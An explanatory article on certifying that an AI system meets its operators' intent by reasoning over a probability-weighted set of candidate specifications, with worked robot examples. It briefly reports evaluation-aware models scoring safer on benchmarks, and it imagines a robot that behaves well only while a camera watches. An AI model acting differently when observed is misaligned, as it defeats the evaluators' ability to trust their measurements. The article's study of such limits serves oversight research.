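# Certifying alignment with operator intent from a learned belief over candidate specifications

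## What the certificate claims and what it assumes

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. A system's operators are the people responsible for it, and operator intent is what they want it to do, whether or not they have written it down. They seldom write all of it down, so an evaluator usually has no complete specification to check the system's behaviour against. One approach is to list candidate specifications and use the operators' feedback to estimate how probable each one is. The evaluator then checks how well the system does under the candidates that remain probable. If it does well enough, the evaluator can issue a certificate, which is a bound on how far the system falls short of operator intent, with a stated level of confidence.

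An operator's full intent is hard to write down. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of "drive safely and comfortably", which nobody knows how to express completely as a scoring formula. Scoring a car by how closely it imitates human drivers is an obvious substitute, but a flawed one, because many people roll slowly through stop signs and because the score gives too little weight to rare, serious errors. A model that gives even odds to hitting a rare obstacle loses very little on average, and it can make up the loss by predicting slightly better where people drive on a wide, empty road.

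Part of the difficulty is that designers lack the time to spell out what they want. A designer might in principle be able to write out her preferences as a program, but not know which program it would be until she has done the work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this "specification uncertainty". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the harder objection that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word covers an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence and an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone fixes the relevant intention before the outcome, almost any harm can later count as "unintended". A certificate therefore needs a target fixed in advance, even if only the operator's feedback gives access to it. An existing written objective helps,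 but it does not settle what the designer intended. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the objective she had in mind.

### The terms, with a small example

A courier robot carries parcels between two buildings. It can follow a paved path in ten minutes or cut across a lawn in six.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. "Always take the path" is a policy. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation. A simple one subtracts a point for every minute of travel. A policy's score is the expected total of these numbers. A *specification* is any explicit statement of intended behaviour that can be used to score what the system does. Most work on this subject uses reward functions, but a logical formula or a written rule would also work.

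The operator has not mentioned the lawn. The *candidate set* contains every specification that the inference gives nonzero probability. Suppose it has three members. All three deduct one point per minute, but the first deducts nothing for crossing the lawn, the second deducts 3 points and the third deducts 20. The *prior* is the probability of each candidate before any feedback, say one third each. The operator then steers the robot by hand once, along the path.

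The *feedback model* is the assumed probability that a person would give this feedback if a certain candidate were what she wanted. A common assumption is that people usually choose the higher-scoring option, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in score. An operator who does not mind the lawn loses four points by taking the path, so under this model she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. Multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability of the feedback under that candidate, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *belief* (or posterior), which is the probability distribution over the candidates after the feedback.

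The *regret* of a policy π under a specification with reward function R is the highest V that any policy can achieve minus the V of π, where V is the expected total reward under R.

| Points lost for crossing the lawn | Prior | Probability of the demonstration | Belief | Regret of "always path" | Regret of "always lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 26.9% | 20.9% | 1 | 0 |
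| 20 | 33.3% | nearly 100% | 77.7% | 0 | 16 |

One demonstration makes the third candidate by far the most probable, but it does not eliminate the other two. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour and found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. They called this degeneracy and suggested heuristics for picking one member of the set. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a probability distribution over the reward functions, using the expert's actions as evidence to update a prior. They also showed that the earlier algorithm is a special case of theirs, because it returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. A single reward function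 is enough for choosing a policy, but a certificate depends on how much probability the other candidates still hold and how badly the policy does under them.

### The claim

Write π for the policy, R* for the specification that truly matches the operator's intent, and D for the feedback. The certificate is the statement

$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi, R^*) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses it in this form as the condition under which a robot may stop asking for demonstrations. The tolerance ε is the largest regret the operator will accept. The confidence α is the share of the belief that must lie on candidates under which the policy's regret is within ε.

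For the courier, "always path" has a regret of at most 1 under two candidates that together hold 98.6% of the belief, so a certificate with ε = 1 and α = 0.95 holds. With ε = 0.5, only the 20-point candidate counts, so the share falls to 77.7% and the certificate fails. The operator can then give more feedback, accept a looser tolerance or try another policy. With realistic candidate sets, the sum over rows becomes an estimate from samples, and the bound must be computed more carefully.

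The certificate does not require anyone to find out which candidate is right. With ε = 1, it makes no difference whether the penalty for crossing the lawn is 3 points or 20. Similarly, the algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, yet its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown function.

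The meaning of a given ε depends on the units of reward. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies every regret, so a threshold in raw points means little unless the points have a natural unit such as minutes. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide regret by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than chance. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and considered anything larger unreasonable. Normalising in this way can reverse a verdict. Under the 3-point candidate, the path is the worse of only two routes by one point, and a robot that tosses a coin loses half a point on average. The normalised regret of "always path" is therefore 2, so the certificate that held comfortably in points fails at every threshold they tested.

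Regret also measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible performance. Marklund and colleagues object that this does not distinguish a system that helps less than it could from one that does damage. They propose a comparison with what would happen if nobody deployed the system. An operator who reads only ε cannot tell whether deploying the policy is better or worse than not deploying it.

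α is a probability over specifications. A 95% certificate does not mean that 95 deliveries in 100 will go well, since regret already averages over the policy's runs. It also does not limit regret under the remaining 5% of the belief. Testing whether 95% certificates are right about 95% of the time requires knowing the true reward. Trinh and colleagues checked their bounds in small simulated grid worlds and found them correct in almost all cases. This is good evidence for the arithmetic but weaker evidence about real operators, because the simulations drew the true rewards from the same family as the candidates.

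A guarantee can be given without a belief over candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua split the intent into many narrow requirements, each with its own situations and its own pass mark, and ask whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new ones from the same distribution. Evaluation then needs a lot of data. By the formula for their simplest estimator, it takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples to measure the gap between old and new requirements to within 0.1 at 95% confidence (as an average squared violation, with losses between 0 and 1). They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and choosing candidates for the certificate is difficult for the same reason.

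### Five premises

The inequality bears on the operator's actual intent only if all of the following hold.

1. The candidate set contains the intent. The belief adds up to one over the candidates, whatever they leave out. If the operator also wants the robot to stay away from a nursery beside the path, no choice between path and lawn will bring that wish into the table, and further demonstrations can raise the confidence of a false certificate. The name for this case is omitted intent. Trinh and colleagues build each candidate as a weighted sum of features of the situation, and they list among their strong assumptions that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

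2. The feedback model describes the person. The operator may have taken the path because the lawn was wet that day, or because she did not know about the shortcut. Ramachandran and Amir assume an expert who tries to maximise total reward, does not experiment, and follows the same rule throughout. They also need a number for how reliably the expert picks good actions, and that number matters. If differences in score count for only a quarter as much in the courier example, the same demonstration leaves 15.9% of the belief on the candidate that ignores the lawn. The share within ε = 1 drops from 98.6% to 84.1%, and the 95% certificate is gone. Real people do slip: in a study that Trinh and colleagues ran with 11 participants, 14% of the demonstrations in a grid world and 8% in a driving task were suboptimal, although the participants knew the reward function or had designed it themselves.

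3. The calculation of the belief is correct. Three candidates fit in a table, but a continuous range of reward weights does not. Programs usually approximate the belief with a random walk that, given enough steps, visits candidates in proportion to their probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that their walk gets there in a reasonable number of steps when the prior is uniform; the proof does not extend to the other priors they suggest. Trinh and colleagues add a safety margin for a small number of samples. The margin treats the samples as true draws from the belief, so it gives no protection against a walk that stopped too early.

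4. The situations tested cover those of use. Regret always refers to some environment. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, make this part of their definition: a policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state in it, the policy's value is within ε of the best. Trinh and colleagues use a weaker measure, an average over starting states, in which a large loss from a rare start can disappear. Neither covers a courier that moves to another campus. Großmann reports a result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify such properties over an unbounded range of inputs, and grants that worst-case results of this kind leave room for guarantees on narrow tasks.

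5. The system in use behaves as the policy tested. Further training can change the policy, and a certificate for the old one does not carry over by itself. Behaviour can also differ between tests and use without any retraining. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a system's awareness of being under evaluation can inflate its measured safety.

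### Two beliefs that are easy to confuse

The belief in the certificate is about what the operator wants. An evaluator may also hold a belief about what the system is pursuing, and the two can look alike because each is a probability distribution over reward functions. Brown and colleagues distinguish the human's reward function, R, from the robot's, R′. They do not require the two to be equal, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. A robot that acts rationally on R′ is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R.

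The operator's feedback is evidence about R, while the system's actions and its answers to questions are evidence about R′. The mathematics can be the same for both. Ng and Russell already named both uses: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising.

Suppose the courier always takes the path during tests, and the operator strongly objects to tyre marks on the lawn. The robot might be avoiding the lawn, or it might be staying in view of a camera beside the path. Its regret in the tests is zero either way, because regret depends on what the policy does and not on why, so the certificate is correct for those tests. But if someone moves the camera, a robot that was staying in view of it may drive onto the lawn. A belief about the system's goal is therefore most useful for predicting behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Assuming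 that the system is rational doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, because, as Brown and colleagues point out, every policy is rational under a reward function that is zero everywhere. Conversely, an evaluator may be certain that the robot minimises travel time but have no idea whether the operator minds about the lawn.

Different parties can hold the belief about the operator. In the game defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), the system holds it. The human and the robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. Trinh and colleagues' robot also holds the belief, and uses it to decide when it has had enough demonstrations. In Brown and colleagues' work, the belief can belong to an evaluator, who infers the reward function of a person unable to write it down and builds a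 test from it. Marklund and colleagues assign the uncertainty to the designer or a third party. They argue that a prior the designer installs in the agent is part of the agent, and therefore part of what is being evaluated.

Their argument applies fairly strongly to a system that certifies itself. A courier whose built-in prior assigns zero probability to anyone objecting to its crossing the lawn will cross it and compute zero regret. An outside evaluator with a separate prior might notice the error.

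## Choosing the candidate specifications and the prior

An evaluator must list the candidate specifications and assign each a probability before any feedback arrives. This was easy for the courier, because the three candidates differed only in the penalty for crossing the lawn. Real operators also care about exceptions, the order of steps, and things they have never thought to mention. The form of the candidates determines whether the belief can represent these wishes.

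### Weighted sums of features

The most common form is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing situation s, such as the minutes used and whether the wheels are on grass, and w holds one weight for each number. The courier's candidates have the weights (−1, 0), (−1, −3) and (−1, −20). Under this form, a policy's expected total reward is the dot product of w and the policy's expected feature totals, so an evaluator can measure the totals once and then score the policy under thousands of candidates without running it again. Computing regret also requires the best achievable score under each candidate, which still takes a separate planning run for each.

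The features limit what any choice of weights can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that receives terrain only as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those three values matches a person's preferences among grass, dirt and lava.

A score for the current situation also doesn't reflect how the system got there. Suppose the operator wants the courier to get a signature before it hands over a parcel. The situation "parcel handed over" looks the same whether or not anyone signed first. An evaluator can add a feature for "signed", but only after thinking of the rule. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) gives this as a reason to infer a specification directly when a task has a required order or several parts.

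### Formulas about order and history

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and a formula is either true or false of a complete run. The signature rule becomes "no handover until there is a signature". If a run scores 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, a policy's value is its probability of success, and its regret is the best attainable probability minus its own. This gives ε a natural unit, probability, although a near miss then scores the same as a disaster. Formulas are also easy to combine, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) count this among the main reasons for using them in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Joining two formulas with "and" requires both, whereas a robot that maximises the sum of two reward functions may sacrifice one for the other.

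There are far too many formulas to list, so *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a template with three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must eventually finish, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a given order. Each candidate is one selection of conditions, subtasks and pairs. People have to supply the vocabulary beforehand, including the test for whether, say, a plate is in its place according to sensor data.

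Their feedback model gives more weight to strict formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible patterns of true and false, and the model assigns equal probability to each, so a run is less likely to satisfy a strict formula by chance. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, each extra clause in the stricter one doubles its odds relative to the other. One violation cancels about four satisfying demonstrations.

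The team tested the method on 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table, where the true rule was to place the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The inferred formulas overlapped with the true one by more than 90%. But under one of the priors, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required placing the fork before the spoon, which people had happened to do in 67 of the runs. Each violation cancels four conforming runs, so the four violations cancelled only 16 of the 67, and the formula kept the habit as a requirement. A later version of the method, in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), adds runs that an expert has marked as unacceptable. These count against every formula they satisfy, which helps remove candidates that are too lax.

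Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, asked what a robot should do with such a belief. The belief they used, learned from 30 table-setting demonstrations, covered 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. They trained one policy to satisfy the single most probable formula. Two others used only the most probable formulas that together held at least 1 − δ of the belief. A fourth maximised average satisfaction over all 25, weighted by probability. The paper calls this last criterion "minimum regret", but because it is an average, it does not bound the regret under any one candidate.

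| What the policy aimed to satisfy | Formulas used | Different placement orders | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable formula | 1 | 10,215 | 10,080 |
| Most probable formulas, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most probable formulas, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Weighted average of all formulas | 25 | 1,962 | 3 |

Planning for the most probable formula broke a true rule in half the runs, because that formula lacked one of the ordering constraints. This is strong evidence for keeping the whole belief. Planning for three formulas still left out the true one, but only 13 runs went wrong, presumably because the three together contained its constraints. The cautious policies also used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders.

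The policy with the best average can still fail certification. In another of their examples, a formula with probability 0.8 requires a visit to a certain place, and two formulas that share the remaining 0.2 forbid it. The policy with the best average always makes the visit. It satisfies candidates holding only 80% of the belief, so it would not qualify for a 95% certificate.

### Written principles

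Many wishes about a language model, such as that it should be polite without flattering, have no obvious translation into features or propositions, but a candidate can also be a short text. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. It looks for a "constitution" of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. A model first proposes principles that would explain each choice, and a program groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. The model then votes on the pairs according to each principle separately, and the program keeps the principles with the highest number of correct votes minus incorrect votes.

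In one test they reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences between responses, so that a model could not succeed by following its usual preferences. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without principles. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so their effect depended on the model that applied them.

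Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They point out that a list of principles does not settle what to do when the principles conflict. With the principles held fixed, a language model judging by the whole list agreed with a majority vote across the individual principles 73% of the time. Votes cast by different models also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes cast by the same model. So a written candidate is incomplete until the evaluator also names the model that applies it and the rule for combining its principles. Otherwise the same policy could have low regret under one reading of the text and high regret under another.

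The search also returns one best list, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that other lists could compress the same data. A certificate would need probabilities for those other lists. By default, their program discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, to avoid rules too specific to generalise. This is sensible for summarising a dataset, but it can remove a rule about a rare and serious situation before anyone weighs the evidence for it.

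### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes the operator has already written a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as an observation about what she wants, in a method they call inverse reward design. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Write w̃ for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights she intends and M̃ for that environment. The likelihood is

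$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ produces a run ξ with feature totals φ(ξ). The expectation is the average score of such runs under the intended weights, and β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The belief comes from multiplying the exponential by the prior and dividing by a normalising constant, the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without this constant, a candidate that gives every run a high score would look probable merely because its scores are high. Computing the constant exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible reward, so the team either samples some of the rewards or treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

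The courier example shows that how much a written reward tells us about the lawn depends on where the designer tested the robot. Suppose she wrote only "minus one point per minute". If she tested the robot in a paved yard, a lawn penalty would have changed nothing there, so all three candidates keep their prior of one third. Now suppose she tested it on the campus and could have written either no penalty or a large one. With β = 1 and a robot that picks the best route, the belief becomes 57% for no penalty, 43% for 3 points and almost zero for 20.

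*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as random and the written one as a proxy for it, but assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy does not depend on the environment. Inverse reward design needs the proxy to depend on the test site, because it uses that dependence to infer which weights the designer had no reason to check. The intended reward may also be richer than anything the designer could write, since *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over true rewards and a workable way to approximate the belief.

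The original experiment took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot was supposed to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she forgot that lava might exist. The test map was 5% lava, so a robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A second robot sampled reward weights from the belief and planned for the worst sampled value of each square. In the simple versions, where each terrain had its own feature, this robot reliably avoided the lava.

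A harder version had no feature for lava. Each terrain type produced 50 noisy numbers, and the designer's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target squares only. The robot still avoided lava when the reward used these numbers directly. Both robots did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier trained on the three known terrains. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could mistake a lava square for a target. The robot with a belief did worse because its inference became harder. Its candidates were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, but the behaviour they had to explain came from planning on classified terrain, and classification is not a linear function of those numbers.

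The experiments are small, and the simulated designers fit the method's assumptions fairly well. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar thing will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold, along with dangers such as lava. Planning for the worst candidate requires a baseline, because adding a constant to one candidate's scores can change which candidate looks worst. The best results came from using the robot's behaviour in training as the baseline. Regret avoids this problem by comparing each policy with the best one under the same candidate.

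### When sources disagree

An operator's written instructions may conflict with their behaviour. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant for the shortest flight, but her past bookings favour cheap ones. Her request suggests that she loses 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, while her bookings suggest 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The four flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively.

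The standard rule would multiply the likelihoods of the two sources, which works if both feedback models are right. When the sources conflict because one model is wrong, every candidate is very improbable under at least one of them, but rescaling the tiny products still produces a confident belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues include a version in which each source equals the true weights plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. For Alice, the resulting belief centres on 5 points per dollar and 5 per hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and it would be exactly as narrow if the sources had agreed. It favours the five-hour flight, which is not the best choice under either source. The probability that either the cheapest or the shortest flight is best is below one in 100,000.

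They ask for a broader belief instead. Either source may have some individual weights wrong, so the belief should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. It should also include intermediate trade-offs, such as Alice being willing to pay a few dollars to save an hour. Where the sources lead to the same behaviour, most candidates should lead to it too. The behaviours that the two sources lead to should be about equally probable.

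No method they compare fully meets all of these demands, because some of them conflict. In their cooking example, one source strongly rewards cake, the other strongly rewards toast, and both mildly reward pasta. Flour can be made into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast, and neither step can be undone. If both sources are wrong about the food they reward most, Alice may want only pasta, so the robot should leave the flour alone. But maximizing either source's reward would lead to cake or toast rather than pasta, so a robot that relies on the sources' agreement should make dough.

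Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates robots that follow each source, mixes the resulting runs in varying proportions, and infers a reward from each mixture. They prove that following any reward in the resulting belief earns, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources, which is a modest guarantee if both are bad. The method also leaves out the pasta-only reward, although a variant that first mixes individual weights includes it.

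The broader belief is usually safer for a certificate, but including the right candidate is not enough. The normal-noise version gives every set of weights a nonzero probability density, yet a 95% certificate can hold regardless of any group of candidates that together have less than 5% of the probability. What each source recommends must keep enough probability for the certificate to fail when it should.

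### What feedback cannot tell apart

Two specifications are identifiable from a kind of feedback if an evaluator with an unlimited amount of it could tell them apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this for demonstrators who always act optimally and for two common models of people who sometimes make mistakes. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found for optimal behaviour remains under most such models, even if the evaluator knows the person's whole policy.

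Scale is the simplest case, since it never changes the best policy. It does affect behavior if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a person who cares ten times as much then behaves just like one who is ten times as careful. Evaluators therefore fix the scale, often by requiring the weight vector to have length one, and estimate or assume carefulness separately.

This choice affects the certificate. In the courier's original points, a needless detour has a regret of 4 if the operator does not mind the lawn, and crossing the lawn has a regret of 16 if she minds it by 20 points. Scaling each weight vector to length one leaves the first regret at 4 but reduces the second to 0.8, so the more serious mistake looks smaller. Fixing the value of a minute at one point is better here, because a minute plausibly means the same thing under every candidate.

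The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so a search for any reward that explains the demonstrations can return it. A belief based on noisy choices does better, because under the zero reward the operator would choose her route at random. But if the courier's candidates include the zero reward, with equal priors, it still has 28% of the belief after the operator takes the path once. Every policy has zero regret under it, so this 28% counts in favour of any policy. Including it raises the share of the belief under which "always lawn" has no regret from 22% to 44%. Fixing the reward's scale, either by length or by the value of a minute, removes this candidate.

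Potential shaping is harder to spot. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every place s and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a courier might gain a point for every ten metres it gets closer to the door and lose a point for every ten metres it moves away. Over a whole delivery, the additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Every route to the same door therefore gets the same total bonus, so the choice of route gives no evidence about whether the operator has such a bonus in mind. (If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the intermediate terms cancel in the same way.) The bonus also leaves regret unchanged, since it shifts the best policy's score by the same amount as any other's.

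The cancellation depends on where each action leads. Suppose the bonus is attached to the action "go through the east gate" because the gate led towards the door during the demonstrations. If builders reroute the path behind the gate, the courier may collect the bonus and end up further from the door.

Other differences are also harmless only while the surroundings stay the same. Suppose one operator penalises crossing the lawn by 5 points and another by 20. On the original campus the path takes four minutes longer, so both want the robot to use it, and a robot built for either has no regret under the other. On a campus where the path takes ten minutes longer, the first operator prefers the lawn and the second still prefers the path, so a robot built for the first has a regret of 10 under the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise say that getting the behaviour right is enough in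 the environment that produced the feedback, but that a belief used in other environments has to contain the true reward.

The operators' errors could in principle distinguish these two, because under the courier's feedback model the first would take the path 73% of the time and the second almost always. This evidence depends entirely on the assumed pattern of errors, which is fragile because real people may have other reasons for an odd choice. Asking for feedback on several campuses is sounder. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

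### The prior

Feedback can correct a poor prior only where it distinguishes between the candidates. If two candidates make the feedback equally likely, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however much feedback is collected.

A uniform prior favors different candidates depending on how the evaluator measures them. The path becomes the better route when the lawn penalty reaches 4 points. If penalties from 0 to 20 are all equally likely, the chance that the operator prefers the lawn is 20% before any feedback. If the evaluator instead spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the penalty, from 0.1 to 20, that chance is 70%. Both priors can be called uniform, so an evaluator should report whether the certificate holds under each.

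A sparse prior assumes that most features have zero weight. This is attractive when there are hundreds of features and few demonstrations, because the belief is less likely to give weight to features that matter only by coincidence. But it is risky in the cases that inverse reward design is meant to catch. If the designer tested the robot where there was no lava, her written reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava. If the prior gives this weight a 95% chance of being zero, independently of the others, the belief will too. A 95% certificate may then allow the robot to drive through lava without any evidence that the operator would accept it.

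A prior can also favour simplicity by penalising length, for example by halving a formula's probability for each extra clause. Under the strictness-favouring feedback model of Shah and Kamath's team, one satisfying demonstration cancels that penalty, and a second puts the stricter formula ahead. Designers can also build in a preference for simplicity without noticing. One of the team's priors shuffles the subtasks into a random order and then breaks the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. With five subtasks, the rule "any order will do" gets a prior probability of 0.81%, because every shuffle can produce it. Each of the 120 complete sequences gets only 0.2%, although together they get 24%.

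The choice of prior affected the results in simulation. In the 2021 version of the work, a robot had to visit four places in a fixed order. A prior over branching task structures came closer to the true rule than the shuffling prior when there were few demonstrations. The shuffling prior recovered the exact rule with more demonstrations, while the branching prior still had not done so after 30.

A prior of zero differs from a very small one because no evidence can raise it. If a candidate starts at one in a million and each demonstration doubles its odds, it reaches even odds after about 20 demonstrations, but a candidate that starts at zero stays there. Another task in the same simulations had five places, of which three needed a fixed order and two could come at any time. The simplest of the team's priors allows only complete sequences of all five, so it gave the true rule a probability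 of zero. The team could leave that prior out of the test because they had written the true rule themselves. An evaluator working with a real operator would see only probabilities that sum to one across 120 sequences, all of them wrong.

Giving unlikely candidates a small probability does little harm, while ruling them out can make a certificate worthless. However, no prior can help if the form chosen for the specifications cannot express what the operator wants.

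## Updating the belief from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Once an evaluator has chosen the candidates and the prior, the feedback model determines how far each piece of feedback moves the belief. The courier example used the Boltzmann model, which also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice, such as pushing a robot aside or switching it off.

### The Boltzmann model

Suppose a person picks one option c* from a set C, and r(c) is the score of option c under candidate r. The model gives her choice the probability

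$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

The confidence parameter β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so her feedback carries no information. As β grows, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. In the limit, each choice eliminates every candidate under which some other option scores higher, so a single mistake can permanently eliminate the true candidate.

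*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for this formula. If an evaluator knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy of all patterns of choice with that average, which means that it assumes the least beyond the average itself. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) also cites studies in which the model predicted human actions accurately. An evaluator can replace the model, for instance with one of someone who acts perfectly except for rare lapses, without changing the rest of the procedure.

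### A mail robot

A mail robot can reach an office by a short route, which takes 4 minutes and crosses 2 carpet squares, or by a long route, which takes 6 minutes and crosses none. The utility of a run is minus the number of minutes, minus w for each carpet square. The evaluator initially considers w = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely. β is 1, and the operator sends the robot by the long route.

The short route scores −4 − 2w and the long route scores −6. If w = 0, she chooses the long route with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119. This probability rises to 0.5 if w = 1, where the routes tie, and to 0.982 if w = 3.

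| w | Short route | Long route | Chance of choosing long | Prior | Belief after one long choice | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.119 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −6 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −10 | −6 | 0.982 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

As with the courier, the update multiplies the prior by the chances, which gives 0.040, 0.167 and 0.327. Dividing each product by their total of 0.534 gives the belief after one choice: 0.07, 0.31 and 0.61. For the second choice, this belief replaces the prior and the chances stay the same.

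Two long choices nearly eliminate w = 0, but w = 1 loses probability slowly. The two routes tie under w = 1, so each long choice only about halves its odds relative to w = 3, and a larger β would barely help. A short choice has a much larger effect. If the operator sends the robot over the carpet on the third day, the belief becomes 0.08, 0.81 and 0.11 for w = 0, 1 and 3, because an operator with w = 3 would almost never choose that route, while one with w = 1 would choose either route equally often.

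### Other feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's main claim is that many kinds of feedback fit the same formula once an evaluator has specified the options the person was choosing from and a grounding, their term for a rule that maps each option to a robot behaviour. The person may never have been shown the options. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score robot behaviour but not a person's push or sentence.

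| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | The run itself |
| Comparison | The two runs on display | The run itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path after the push has bent it |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
| Praise or criticism | Praise, or criticise | The run the robot made, or the run the person expected |
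| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Past behaviour that would lead to that state |

A person who demonstrates an option rejects all the alternatives, rather than just one as in a comparison. The mail robot has only two routes, so demonstrating the long one is as informative as preferring it to the short one. If there were also a middle route that took 5 minutes and crossed one square, demonstrating the long route would change the belief to 0.07, 0.26 and 0.67. Preferring the long route to the short one, without considering the middle route, would give 0.07, 0.31 and 0.61.

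Suppose the robot is heading for the carpet and the operator makes a physical correction by pushing it sideways. The push directly changes the robot's position at a single moment. The grounding spreads that change smoothly over the rest of the path while keeping the start and end fixed. The likelihood compares the bent path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. Since all of these paths end at the same office, the correction is evidence about the carpet but not about whether the operator wants the mail delivered to that office.

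A single switch-off can be strong evidence about w. Suppose the robot sets out on the short route and the operator switches it off just before the carpet. Assume that this run scores −8 whatever w is, because the mail never arrives. Letting the robot continue would score −4, −6 or −10, depending on w, so the probability that she switches it off is 0.018, 0.119 or 0.881. Starting from equal priors, the switch-off raises the belief in w = 3 to 87%, more than two choices of the long route did. If she lets the robot continue, the belief in w = 3 instead falls to 6%, but this inference holds only if she was watching.

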